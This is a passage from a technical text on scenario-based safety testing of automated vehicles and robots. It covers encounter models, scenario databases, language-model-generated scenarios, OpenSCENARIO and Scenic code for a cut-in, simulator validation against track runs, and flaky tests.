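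### Encounter models for aircraft

Designers of aircraft collision avoidance systems have even fewer examples to work from, because radar records very few near collisions. They build a statistical model that generates new encounters instead of compiling a list of recorded ones. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built such models for American airspace using recordings from more than a hundred radars.

The engineers convert each radar track into altitude, airspeed, climb rate and turn rate, and sort the values into bins. With ten bins for each of the four quantities there are 10,000 combinations, most of them with too few examples to count reliably. A Bayesian network reduces the problem by assuming that each quantity depends directly on only a few others, for instance:

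P(altitude, speed, climb, turn) = P(altitude) × P(speed | altitude) × P(climb | altitude) × P(turn | speed)

This version needs only 10 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 310 probabilities, which the engineers estimate by counting. A second set of probabilities gives the chance that an aircraft will change its climb or turn in the next second. Sampling from both sets produces a complete flight path, and the simulator positions two such paths so that the aircraft are on course to pass close to each other.

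Sampling two aircraft's paths independently is reasonable when the pilots fly by sight and are unaware of each other, but not when an air traffic controller is directing them apart. Lincoln Laboratory therefore built a separate model for those encounters from recorded pairs of aircraft. Radar misses much low-altitude flight, and the recorded paths may already reflect the effect of collision avoidance equipment on board.

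Unlike most road catalogs, an encounter model assigns probabilities to its scenarios. If a system fails in one simulated encounter in 1,000, and an aircraft meets such an encounter once in 10,000 flight hours, the failure rate is one in 10 million flight hours. The encounter rate has to come from separate data.

### Shared databases

No single company records enough rare events. If ten companies each contributed 362 cut-ins, a kind of cut-in missing from the pool could make up at most 0.08% of all cut-ins, a tenth of the earlier figure. This holds only if the companies recorded the same sort of traffic and defined a cut-in the same way.

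Safety Pool, run by the University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI, lets organisations exchange scenarios and compare results on them. StreetWise, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, extracts scenarios from recorded driving and keeps statistics on how often they occur. The EU-funded SUNRISE project, which started in 2022, took a federated approach, in which owners keep their databases and a common interface passes each query to those databases. An engineer could request motorway cut-ins in rain without knowing how each database stores them.

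Once developers can train a controller on shared scenarios, a good result on those scenarios may show only that the controller has learned them. An assessor who wants to know how it handles other cases has to keep some scenarios private.

### Scenarios generated by language models

Language models can help fill gaps in the catalog with little effort, since they can produce thousands of descriptions of unusual situations. But a generated scenario is useful only if it follows the rules of the test, could plausibly happen and covers something the catalog doesn't already.

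Hodge and colleagues tested the first of these on a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles in a circular room without hitting obstacles. One small language model generated the layouts and another criticised them. When the researchers removed the description of the room from the prompt, the generating model produced obstacles of size 4, above the limit of 3. When they removed the description of the robot, it put obstacles on the robot's starting point. These errors are easy to catch because ordinary software can check sizes and positions.

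Plausibility is harder to check. Another language model could judge it, but *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness* (2025) found that models judged realism more consistently on some types of road than on others. Hubert, Elghazaly and Frank (2025), in *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation*, avoided part of the problem by starting from real scenes. A language model described each scene in five of the six layers, leaving out digital information, and then changed one layer to create a rare scene. Most of the scene stayed realistic, but the changed layer might not have been realistic.

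Hubert and colleagues also measured how novel the generated scenes were. They turned each description into a list of numbers and computed its similarity to every real scene in the reference set, with 1 meaning identical. A generated scene's score is its highest similarity to any real scene, so a score near 1 indicates a near-copy. An earlier version of the measure used the lowest similarity and could not detect copies, because even a copied scene differs greatly from some other scene in the set.

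A simpler variant only counts the objects of each type. Two vehicles, a pedestrian and a fallen object become (2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), with zeros for cyclists, animals and anything else. Doubling every count leaves the similarity at 1. Moving a car from the next lane into the gap ahead also leaves it at 1, so the measure would not distinguish a cut-in from ordinary traffic. "Rare" also means rare in the reference set, which may lack some ordinary situations.

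A large number of scenarios is weak evidence of variety. *Txt2Sce* (2025) generates scenarios from written reports, then creates variants by changing and recombining parts of those scenarios. The paper reports manual checks of whether the language model interpreted the reports correctly and whether the simulations matched them. But it measures diversity by counting variants along the same dimensions that the method varies, which makes a large count almost inevitable.

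A better test is whether generated scenarios find failures that simpler methods miss. Hodge and colleagues compared 512 layouts generated by a language model with two sets of 512 random ones, running a robot 50 times in each layout. The robot completed the task less often in the generated layouts, but its typical score there was higher. A minority of very bad cases accounted for the lower completion rate. Two of the three worst layouts were an original and its revision, with nearly the same description. The model had described the revision as leaving a clear path and reducing crashes, but the robot hit obstacles 89 times in 50 runs. The experiment shows that language models can beat random placement at finding hard cases for a simple robot. It did not compare them with a search algorithm designed to find failures, and it did not involve a car.

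### Duplicates, stale entries and missing exposure data

Near-copies distort any result that counts scenarios. If a controller fails 10 of 100 distinct scenarios, adding 900 slight variations of one it passes, and passing those too, lowers its failure rate from 10% to 1% with no change in the controller. A large group of scenarios whose results always change together between software versions is a warning sign of near-copies.

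Mühlenstädt and Bause look for duplicate scenarios by representing each traffic scene as a graph, with a point for each vehicle and links that show whether one vehicle is leading, following, alongside or oncoming relative to another. In a cut-in, the link between two cars changes from alongside to leading. Entries with the same sequence of graphs are candidates for merging, but the structure alone does not distinguish a 5-metre gap from a 50-metre one, so someone has to compare the values before deleting an entry.

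Stale entries are easiest to spot when they no longer run. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a comparison of language models that write scenario code, reports that the published scenarios of an earlier system, ChatScene, use an old version of the Scenic scenario language and have compatibility problems with the current one. Other entries still run but describe roads that are no longer in the ODD, such as the roundabouts after Waymo moved to San Francisco. An entry that every version has passed may still be useful, since it could catch a future mistake.

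Missing exposure data trigger no error message. The problem appears when someone treats all entries as equally important or uses a pass rate to estimate how often the car will crash. If a controller fails one of two scenarios, its pass rate is 50% whether the failed scenario occurs every 1,000 kilometres or every 10 million.

Crash databases supply only part of the answer because they leave out situations that ended safely. Najm and colleagues found that 16% of light-vehicle crashes happened in adverse weather, but in a separate trial with 66 drivers, only about 10% of the distance was driven in such weather. Together, the figures suggest a crash rate per mile about 1.7 times that in clear conditions, although 66 drivers are a small sample for a national estimate. Waymo does not weight its 13,000 scenarios by how often they occur. It can therefore use them to show that its software does at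 least as well as NIEON in each group, but not to calculate a crash rate, and it does not claim to.

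## Writing scenarios in a language a simulator can run

A catalog entry such as "a slower car cuts in 40 metres ahead" omits most of the details a simulator needs. An engineer has to specify the road, the vehicles and their starting positions, and what each vehicle does and when. Some actions depend on events during the run, such as the other car changing lanes once the controlled car is close enough, so the language needs triggers. A logical scenario also needs ranges for its parameters, and probabilities if the results will be used to estimate a failure rate.

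This section compares three languages. In OpenSCENARIO XML, the engineer scripts the events. In OpenSCENARIO DSL (domain-specific language), the engineer states constraints and software works out the details. In Scenic, a research language, the engineer defines a probability distribution and software samples scenes from it. ASAM, an industry standards association, maintains both OpenSCENARIO languages, so the DSL has not replaced the XML format despite its higher version number. According to ASAM's *Introduction* to the XML format, version 1.4.0 came out on 8 May 2026. ASAM (2026) released version 2.2.0 of the DSL on 19 March.

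The road usually comes from a separate file in OpenDRIVE, another ASAM format. OpenDRIVE describes road and lane geometry, markings and signals, but nothing that moves. ASAM (2026) lists 1.9.0, from 19 May, as the current version.

### The cut-in in OpenSCENARIO XML

An XML scenario is organised as a storyboard. Stories contain acts, acts contain groups of manoeuvres, and each manoeuvre contains events. An event has one or more actions and a trigger that starts them. This is the event for the cut-in, with "Ego" as the controlled car and "Other" as the slower one:

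```xml
<Event name="CutIn" priority="parallel">
  <Action name="ChangeLane">
    <PrivateAction><LateralAction><LaneChangeAction>
      <LaneChangeActionDynamics dynamicsShape="sinusoidal"
          dynamicsDimension="time" value="3"/>
      <LaneChangeTarget>
        <RelativeTargetLane entityRef="Ego" value="0"/>
      </LaneChangeTarget>
    </LaneChangeAction></LateralAction></PrivateAction>
  </Action>
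  <StartTrigger><ConditionGroup>
    <Condition name="GapReached" delay="0" conditionEdge="none">
      <ByEntityCondition>
        <TriggeringEntities triggeringEntitiesRule="any">
          <EntityRef entityRef="Ego"/>
        </TriggeringEntities>
        <EntityCondition>
          <RelativeDistanceCondition entityRef="Other"
              relativeDistanceType="longitudinal" freespace="true"
              rule="lessThan" value="$StartGap"/>
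        </EntityCondition>
      </ByEntityCondition>
    </Condition>
  </ConditionGroup></StartTrigger>
</Event>
```

- **`Event`** names the event. "Parallel" lets it run alongside other events in the same manoeuvre. The event does not identify the car that moves, because the enclosing manoeuvre group does that.
- **`PrivateAction`, `LateralAction` and `LaneChangeAction`** narrow the action down to one vehicle, then to sideways movement, then to a lane change.
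- **`LaneChangeActionDynamics`** makes the lane change last 3 seconds and follow a smooth S-shaped curve.
- **`RelativeTargetLane`** sets the destination, zero lanes away from Ego, which is Ego's own lane.
- **`Condition`** has no delay. With the edge set to "none", only the current value counts.
- **`TriggeringEntities`** makes Ego the car from which the simulator measures the distance.
- **`RelativeDistanceCondition`** becomes true when the bumper-to-bumper gap along the road falls below the parameter StartGap.

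The catalog's 40-metre gap is measured when the car's side reaches the lane marking, so StartGap should be 50 metres here. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane takes about a second on this curve to reach the marking, and the gap shrinks by 10 metres in that time. An engineer who set StartGap to 40 metres would test a 30-metre cut-in instead.

According to ASAM's *7.6 Conditions and triggers*, a trigger fires when all the conditions in at least one of its groups are true. For example, one group could require a gap below 50 metres and a closing speed above 5 metres per second, while a second group could require 20 seconds of simulated time.

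The format leaves out several things that a test needs, including driver models, detailed vehicle dynamics and a way to record a verdict. A file can set rain, but ASAM leaves its effects to the simulator, so one simulator might only draw raindrops while another also reduces the tyres' grip. The engineer attaches the tested software to Ego as a "controller". The open-source program esmini, which runs these files, also offers controllers for traffic that makes its own decisions.

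### The same cut-in in Scenic

*Scenic* (2020) introduces its language as a probabilistic programming language, which means that a variable can stand for a distribution instead of one value. *Scenic* shows three different traffic jams that came from a single program of about 20 lines. The cut-in takes fewer:

```
param map = localPath('motorway.xodr')
model scenic.simulators.carla.model

EGO_SPEED = Range(15, 36)
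OTHER_SPEED = Range(15, 36)
START_GAP = Range(5, 100)
require OTHER_SPEED < EGO_SPEED

behavior CutIn():
    do FollowLaneBehavior(OTHER_SPEED) until (distance from self to ego) < START_GAP
    do LaneChangeBehavior(ego.laneSection, target_speed=OTHER_SPEED)
    do FollowLaneBehavior(OTHER_SPEED)

ego = new Car with speed EGO_SPEED, with behavior FollowLaneBehavior(EGO_SPEED)
spot = new OrientedPoint following roadDirection from ego for Range(110, 150)
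other = new Car at (spot offset by (-3.5, 0)), with speed OTHER_SPEED, with behavior CutIn()
```

The first two lines load the OpenDRIVE road and the vocabulary for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each `Range` line draws a number uniformly between its limits, and `require` discards any draw in which the other car is not slower than the controlled car. The behaviour keeps the other car in its lane until it is close enough to the controlled car, then moves it into that car's lane and keeps it there.

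The `ego` line creates the controlled car with a simple lane-following behaviour, which the software under test would replace in a real campaign. The line gives no position, so Scenic picks a random one on the road. *David vs. Goliath* notes that Scenic can also choose a car's model and colour at random when the script doesn't specify them. The `spot` line marks a point 110 to 150 metres further along the road, and the last line places the other car 3.5 metres to the left of it. If the controlled car is already in the leftmost lane, this puts the other car off the carriageway, and Scenic rejects the scene.

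The gap in this program differs slightly from the one in the XML fragment because Scenic measures from the centre of one car to the centre of the other. With cars 4.5 metres long, a distance of 50 metres leaves 45.5 metres between the bumpers.

### Drawing the concrete cases

A separate file can hold the values to try for an XML scenario. ASAM's *9.3 Parameter value distribution file* describes ranges with fixed steps, whose values the tool combines in every possible way. Steps of 5 metres for the gap (5 to 100) and 3 metres per second for both speeds (15 to 36) give 20 × 8 × 8 = 1,280 cases. Halving all three steps gives 8,775 cases. With the original steps, the other car is not the slower one in 36 of the 64 speed pairs. The engineer can avoid these pairs by listing complete sets of values instead of ranges.

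The file can also specify random draws, with a seed so that others can repeat them. The built-in distributions include normal, uniform and histogram, but each applies to one parameter independently of the rest, so any link between parameters such as gap and closing speed is lost. An engineer can preserve the link by drawing the combinations elsewhere and listing them in the file as sets of values.

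**Constraint solving.** In the DSL, a scenario describes a set of possible behaviours, which the engineer narrows with statements such as `keep(other_speed < ego_speed)`. A solver then looks for values that meet every constraint. If the engineer fixes the gap at 40 metres and the severity at 0.25 per second, the solver has to find speeds that differ by 10 metres per second, such as 30 and 20 or 33 and 23. This works well for conditions that random draws would rarely meet, but the resulting cases may be atypical and may keep coming from one small part of the allowed set. *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020) notes that probability distributions were optional in M-SDL, a forerunner of the DSL, but are fundamental to Scenic.

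Scenic uses rejection sampling. It draws all the random values, checks the requirements and starts again if any fails. Two speeds drawn from the same range satisfy `OTHER_SPEED < EGO_SPEED` half the time, so each accepted scene takes two attempts on average. The requirement also changes the distribution of speeds. Both speeds average 25.5 metres per second when drawn, but in the accepted scenes the controlled car averages 29 and the other car 22.

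Plain rejection sampling needs many more attempts as events get rarer. Under the exponential curve in the previous section, it would need about 22,000 attempts for each cut-in more severe than 0.5 per second. *Scenic* describes sampling methods that use the program's structure to avoid some of these attempts, and VerifAI, a companion tool, can search the program's scenes for failures.

A distribution in a program may not match the exposure distribution. For example, `Range(5, 100)` makes a gap between 5 and 10 metres as likely as one between 95 and 100. This suits a search for failures but does not measure how often drivers leave such gaps.

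### Cut-ins that never happen

Suppose that a cautious controller approaches the slower car in the next lane and matches its speed at a gap of 60 metres. The gap never falls below 50 metres, so the trigger does not fire and the other car stays in its lane. The run ends without a collision, and a script that checks only for collisions wrongly records a pass. The log shows that the CutIn event never started. Without a stop trigger, the run may also continue until the simulator's time limit.

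The same symptom can have other causes. If the condition's edge is "rising", the trigger fires only when the condition changes from false to true, and ASAM specifies that the first check always counts as false. A run that starts with a gap of 45 metres therefore never triggers the cut-in. In the Scenic program, about 9% of accepted scenes have a closing speed below 1 metre per second. At those speeds, closing the gap from 130 metres to 50 takes at least 80 seconds, so a one-minute run ends before the cut-in can trigger.

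A timer would trigger a cut-in, but not necessarily at the intended distance. Suppose the cars start 100 metres apart, the gap closes at 10 metres per second and the timer is set to 5 seconds. The other car should then cut in when the gap is 50 metres. If the controlled car slows to 25 metres per second after 2 seconds, the gap is still 65 metres when the timer goes off.

It is safer to check whether the intended cut-in took place before judging the controller. If 400 of 1,000 runs contain no cut-in and 30 of the others end in a collision, the controller failed in 5% of the cut-ins it faced, although the rate across all runs is 3%. In *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, Rong, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep these two judgments separate. They also built an "orchestrator" that tracks the controlled car and adjusts the traffic around it. If the car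 arrives late, the orchestrator can slow the vehicle meant to cut in, reroute it or give its role to another vehicle.

Tests in CARLA compared the orchestrator with three other methods, using three cut-ins and two simple rule-based controllers, one assertive and one conservative. The scripted method achieved one of the three intended cut-ins on average, with 30 attempts in total. The orchestrator achieved all three at the first attempt. Three cut-ins are a small sample, and the scripted method did as well as the orchestrator in an overtaking scenario. Still, the cut-in result is consistent with how the scripted method works, since a fixed script cannot adapt when the controlled car does something unexpected.

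### Traffic that cannot react

Vehicles in replayed traffic follow their recorded paths whatever the controlled car does. If a replayed car is 20 metres behind at 30 metres per second, and the controlled car slows to 25 where the original driver did not, the replayed car hits it 4 seconds later. The usual sign is a cluster of rear-end collisions in which the replayed car never brakes. Counting these as failures would penalise the controller for caution.

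More responsive traffic changes the results too, as Glasmacher, Sonntag and Eckstein (2025), in *Comparison of Parametrization Approaches for Scenario-Based Testing*, found in 435,456 simulated runs at one junction. The tested car drove straight on while another vehicle approached from the right in one of three ways:

- At constant speed, with no reaction.
- Adjusting its speed to bring about a collision until a set point, then holding it.
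- Adjusting its speed in this way right up to the junction.

They tested eight simple systems, combining four ways of reacting (including not reacting at all) with two approach speeds. The second kind of traffic produced more crashes than the first when the system had no automatic emergency braking, but fewer when it did, because the other vehicle adjusted its timing towards a direct hit, which braking could prevent more easily than a glancing one. The third kind generally produced the most crashes. None of the eight was a learned controller, but the traffic's behaviour could just as easily change which of two learned controllers looks safer.

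A vehicle that keeps adjusting its speed to cause a crash helps find failures, but the frequency of such crashes on real roads is unknown. Replay preserves real behavior only while the controlled car stays close to what the original driver did. Estimating a failure rate requires a model of how real drivers would react, and a scenario language can only provide a place to attach one.

### One file, several simulators

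A standard format should let developers write a scenario once and run it anywhere, but simulators support different parts of the standard. According to ScenarioRunner's *OpenSCENARIO Support*, this module for CARLA implements version 1.0, which dates from 2020. TIER IV's *OpenSCENARIO Support* describes an interpreter for version 1.2, from 2022, which the company uses to test the open-source driving software Autoware. By their documentation, the two would treat the XML cut-in above very differently:

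| Part of the fragment | ScenarioRunner | TIER IV's interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| S-shaped lane change | Uses a linear one | Stops with an error |
| Duration of 3 seconds | Treats the value as a distance | Accepts it |
| Target lane relative to Ego | Counts from the car that is changing lanes | Stops with a syntax error |
| Distance trigger | Accepts it | Accepts it |

The silent substitutions are more dangerous than TIER IV's errors, which are a nuisance but easy to notice. A linear lane change brings the other car to the lane marking about a quarter of a second earlier, when the gap is 2.5 metres longer. If ScenarioRunner read the value 3 as metres, a car travelling at 20 metres per second would jump across the lane in 0.15 seconds. If the target lane is counted from the other car itself, zero lanes away is the lane it already occupies.

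Pass and fail criteria do not transfer either, because OpenSCENARIO defines none. ScenarioRunner adds its own through stop triggers, while TIER IV uses custom commands that end a run as a success or a failure. Other gaps affect what the controller can see. For example, Eclipse openPASS's *Mapping of OpenSCENARIO Actions* lists indicators and hazard lights as the only supported vehicle lights, so a scripted brake light would have no effect there.

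The DSL is harder to move between simulators because fewer tools can run it. *OSC2Runner* (2026) reports that ScenarioRunner accepts only early DSL drafts that ASAM has since abandoned, and presents a new translator for version 2.2 in CARLA. Rong and colleagues add that the DSL has no official execution model, so two tools could run the same valid scenario differently.

A carefully chosen set of scenarios can run in more than one simulator. *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* (2026) describes a catalog of 13 scenarios in OpenSCENARIO and OpenDRIVE that three simulators can run, and demonstrates one, a vehicle-following scenario, in all three. An earlier Swedish project funded by Vinnova, the national innovation agency, ran its main scenarios in every test environment it had chosen. The project's strongest criticism was that OpenSCENARIO had no high-level way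 to represent manoeuvres. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) converted motorway scenarios for UN Regulation No. 157 and tried the files in esmini and CARLA, but warned that the tools did not support every attribute. These projects show that simulators can share scenario files, but they provide much less evidence that a learned controller would get the same verdict in each simulator.

Before comparing controllers, a developer can run each scenario file with a dummy car that holds its speed. In the XML cut-in, the other car should reach the lane marking about a second after the trigger, with 40 metres between the bumpers. If one simulator gives 42.5 metres and another never starts the lane change, the fault is in the file or the simulator, because the dummy car only held its speed.

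## Checking that the simulator can be trusted

A dummy car can reveal that two simulators run the same cut-in differently, but simulators that agree may still both be wrong about a real road. Researchers call the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this gap can mislead a tester. A simulator that makes driving easier than it really is hides failures and creates false confidence. False alarms occur when the simulator makes driving harder, or is simply faulty, and produces failures that would not happen on the road.

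A small error in the simulated brakes or road surface can produce a false pass or a false failure. In the earlier 20-metre cut-in, controllers A and B both brake at 6 metres per second squared. Controller A passes in simulation with 2.7 metres to spare. On a real wet road that allows only 4 metres per second squared, it would need 21.5 metres to stop and would hit the other car at about 3.5 metres per second. Controller B needs 20.3 metres and crashes in simulation. If the real brakes manage 6.5 metres per second squared, it would need 19.7 metres and just miss the other car.

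False alarms are easier to discover than hidden failures. A developer can try to reproduce a suspicious simulated crash on a test track, but a hidden failure is recorded as a pass, along with thousands of others. A claim that the controller has no failures therefore depends much more on the simulator than a claim that it has a particular failure.

### Validating the parts and then the whole

Validation starts with the intended use, because a simulator can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* explains that under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, users of a test tool have to specify its use cases and show that the tool meets those specifications. If the simulated brakes are 5% too strong, for example, some crashes become near misses and the estimated crash rate is too low. A team comparing two versions of a controller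 can often tolerate the same error, since both versions benefit from it.

Engineers can then check the main models separately:

- **Sensors.** They record a scene on a track, recreate it in the simulator and run the same perception software on both. For the cut-in, they might compare how soon the software notices the other car leaving its lane. For the runway detector, they would compare its misses on real and simulated approach images.
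- **Vehicle.** They send identical steering and braking commands to the real and the simulated car and compare the responses. Delays matter as much as braking force. Controller A's 2.7 metres would disappear if the real brakes responded 0.27 seconds later than the simulated ones.
- **Traffic.** They compare simulated gaps, speeds and reactions with recorded ones. Matching the gaps is not enough if simulated drivers always make room for the controlled car and real drivers don't.

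Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues also separate out the road and weather, the car's estimate of its own position, and the computer that runs the driving software. A slower computer in the car can delay braking even if every other model is perfect.

These checks help locate an error, but they don't show how errors combine. If the simulated sensor detects the other car 0.1 seconds too early and the simulated brakes respond 0.1 seconds too late, the errors may cancel out, and whole runs may match reality until someone corrects one of the models. The developer therefore also has to compare complete simulator runs with runs on a track or road, using the same software, scenario and pass criteria.

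*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) examines which part of the gap between simulation and reality matters most. It compares four set-ups for a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor on indoor tracks: full simulation, a real car that received simulated images, a real car with virtual obstacles added to its real images, and fully real runs. Differences in what the car perceived changed its behaviour more than differences in how it moved. Full simulation also understated how much real runs vary. Errors in simulating tyre grip and braking probably matter less for a model car on a track 4 metres across than for a car on a motorway, so the ranking may not hold for a full-size car.

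The last step is to state the range in which the comparison holds. Track runs with closing speeds up to 10 metres per second on dry asphalt support simulated cut-ins within those limits. A simulated cut-in at 15 metres per second in rain is an extrapolation that the developer has to justify. The range also depends on which versions of the simulator and controller were tested. A new sensor model can improve the simulation in daylight and make it worse at night, and a retrained controller may drive into situations that the old one avoided.

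### Testing simulated verdicts on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked how well verdicts from simulation carried over to a full-size car. They used Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software from Baidu, and a detailed virtual copy of part of the GoMentum Station test site in California. In their scenario, written in Scenic, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, pausing briefly on the way. They varied the delay before the pedestrian set off (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before the pause (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds).

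A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, but its sides are only 0.95 metres away, so a run could count as unsafe even if the pedestrian was beside the car and not in much danger.

About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases for the track: two that had failed, three that had passed but lay close to failing cases, and two that had passed with only safe cases around them. A motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. About eight people spent half a day setting up and another half day doing around 25 runs, and the analysis covers 23 of them.

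| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe, but close to failing cases (3 cases) | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Safe, with safe neighbours (2 cases) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

When cases that were unsafe in simulation were run on the track, 62.5% of the runs were also unsafe. For cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% of the track runs were also safe. One of the five unsafe runs ended in a collision with the dummy. Simulation was clearly useful for choosing what to test on the track, since few randomly chosen cases would have been unsafe even in simulation.

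The results are much weaker evidence of how many failures the simulator missed. About 26 of the 1,294 cases failed in simulation, and if five eighths of those were also unsafe on the track, the simulator would have found 16 real failures. If just 1.3% of the 1,268 cases that passed were unsafe on the track, it would have missed as many as it found. The five runs of the safest cases cannot rule that out, because even with a 45% failure rate, five runs in a row would all be safe about one time in twenty.

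The distances also varied widely. In one case that had passed in simulation with 5.85 metres between the centres, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy on the track. In another, the smallest distance was 4.78 metres in simulation but ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs. Some of this spread came from the track equipment, because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

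To reduce the effect of such differences, Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five times, using the actual timings from the track. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch in position or time. Two otherwise identical paths that differ by 1 metre at one point, or by 1 second throughout, have a distance of 1. The average distance between the real path and its simulations ranged from 5.1 to 10.9, compared with 1.1 to 3.7 among repeated simulations of the same run. A small enough bound on this distance would let engineers transfer a guarantee from simulation to reality, but Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough for that.

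They suggested several causes. The simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator did not correctly model a slight uphill slope. Apollo also would not start from the real car's exact position, so they had to move the simulated car slightly. Differences in the simulated sensor data and in the computers running Apollo may have contributed too.

Simulation and track tests can also agree that a case is unsafe when the causes differ. Replaying the six unsafe track runs suggested that one failure was in perception, one in prediction and four in planning. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Fremont and colleagues did not diagnose the simulated failures in the same way, so those may have had different causes.

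### What studies of the gap measure

Fremont and colleagues looked at both the car's behaviour and the final verdict. Most research on the gap is narrower. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 peer-reviewed studies that measure the gap or try to reduce it, selected from 4,195 publications. They sorted most of the measurements into four families:

| What the study compared | Studies |
|---|---|
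| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour or the path taken | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration and steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies used at least two of these families, nine used at least three, and three used all four. These counts imply that 140 studies used exactly one and 34 used none.

A study that uses only one family usually cannot show whether an error matters. More realistic camera images may leave the car's braking unchanged, whereas a delay too short to notice can turn a pass into a crash if the car has only centimetres to spare. To show whether an error matters, a study must follow it from the sensor through the car's behaviour to the pass-or-fail result. The review did not record how many studies did this, and even the three studies that used all four families may not have.

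The review found 179 studies that tried to reduce the gap and 132 that directly compared simulation with reality. Some of those comparisons were open-loop, using recorded data instead of a moving vehicle. Much of the work would also be hard to repeat, because 188 of the studies reported no public code, data or other material. The review covers only peer-reviewed papers, so companies may have better unpublished evidence.

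### Simulators that disagree with each other

Track tests are expensive, and checking against a second simulator costs less. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) can run each scenario in either a fast, simple simulator or a slow, detailed one. For one of the study's two driving systems, the detailed simulator (CARLA) produced laser-scanner data and modelled the car as a solid body. The simple simulator gave the software the exact position of every obstacle and used a basic steering model. It ran an emergency-braking scenario 1.8 times as fast as CARLA.

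Sorokin and colleagues consider it more serious when a controller passes in the simple simulator but fails in the detailed one than the reverse, because a tester who used only the simple simulator would miss the failure. They ran a sample of scenarios in both simulators and trained a classifier to predict when the verdicts would match. They then used the simple simulator for a new scenario only if the classifier predicted a match with high confidence. Across three scenarios, including a cut-in, this approach found 2.1 times as many failures as testing in the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed simulations. Every failure counted also occurred in the detailed simulator, but Sorokin and colleagues did not reproduce the failures on a track.

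*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) prioritises cases in which several simulators give the same verdict, on the intuition that these are more reliable. This is a sensible way to remove the peculiarities of a single simulator, but it does not catch mistakes that the simulators share. Two simulators that both omit the effect of rain on tyre grip will both pass controller A on a wet road. Disagreement is more informative because it means at least one simulator is wrong about that case, unless the verdicts also vary from run to run.

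### The same test with different results

Simulators often give different results when the same test is repeated. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that CARLA gave significantly different results in repeated tests with the same starting conditions and events. Engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the test or the software. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky. *SensoDat* (2024) notes that drones also behave differently from one simulation to another,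 as well as between simulated and real tests.

Some of this variation comes only from the simulator, and some would also occur in the real vehicle. For a small wheeled robot, *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several sources of variation: the physics engine, rounding in calculations, the order of events, the neural network's computing time and delays in messages between programs. An engineer should remove variation that comes only from the simulator, but removing variable computing time may hide failures, because the real robot has it too. In the pedestrian tests, the simulator was deterministic, so the differences between repeated runs came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

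A single run is weak evidence when results vary. If a cut-in ends in a collision in one run out of five, a single run misses the problem 80% of the time. By the same arithmetic as for failure-free miles, 14 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision. Engineers can save effort by first measuring how much repeated runs differ. If the smallest gap varies by 10 centimetres between runs, one run is enough for controller A's margin of 2.7 metres, but a margin of 5 centimetres needs repeated runs.

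Some researchers discard flaky tests, as the 2022 study did when it built its dataset. This makes sense for training a program to select tests, but in a safety campaign it may remove the scenarios closest to the boundary between passing and failing, where small variations are most likely to change the verdict.

### Neural simulators and world models

Conventional simulators draw a scene from hand-built models of roads, cars and light. Neural simulators learn some or all of this from recordings. Some reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions and render it from new positions. Others, called world models, generate what the sensors would observe next, based on past observations and the controller's actions. These methods can produce much more realistic images, but the images may still show events that would not happen in reality.

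If the original driver braked when another car cut in, but the tested controller keeps going, the simulator has to generate the images from the new position and the other driver's reaction, neither of which is in the recording. Because recorded traffic contains very few crashes, a world model might also learn that cars nearly always avoid each other, and generate a last-moment escape that no real driver would manage. The controller would then seem safer than it is, which would be especially dangerous because the simulated escape would look plausible.

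Realism scores can miss such errors. Eighteen of the 235 studies used the Fréchet inception distance or a similar measure, which compares the overall statistics of generated images or videos with those of real ones. Because the measure does not compare each cut-in with a real counterpart, a simulator can score well even if it places the other car 2 metres too far away in one of them.

Waymo has announced a world model with controllable output for several sensors. The announcement is the developer's own account of what the system can do, and independent evidence would have to come from tests on data that Waymo used to train neither the simulator nor the driving software. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues suggest checking views from new positions, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors. In the cut-in, for example, the other car should not change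 shape from one frame to the next, and the camera and laser scanner should put it at the same distance. Even a simulator that passed all these checks would still need a comparison of whole runs with reality. (How much of the ODD such a simulator can reproduce is a separate question of coverage.)

### ISO/PAS 34506

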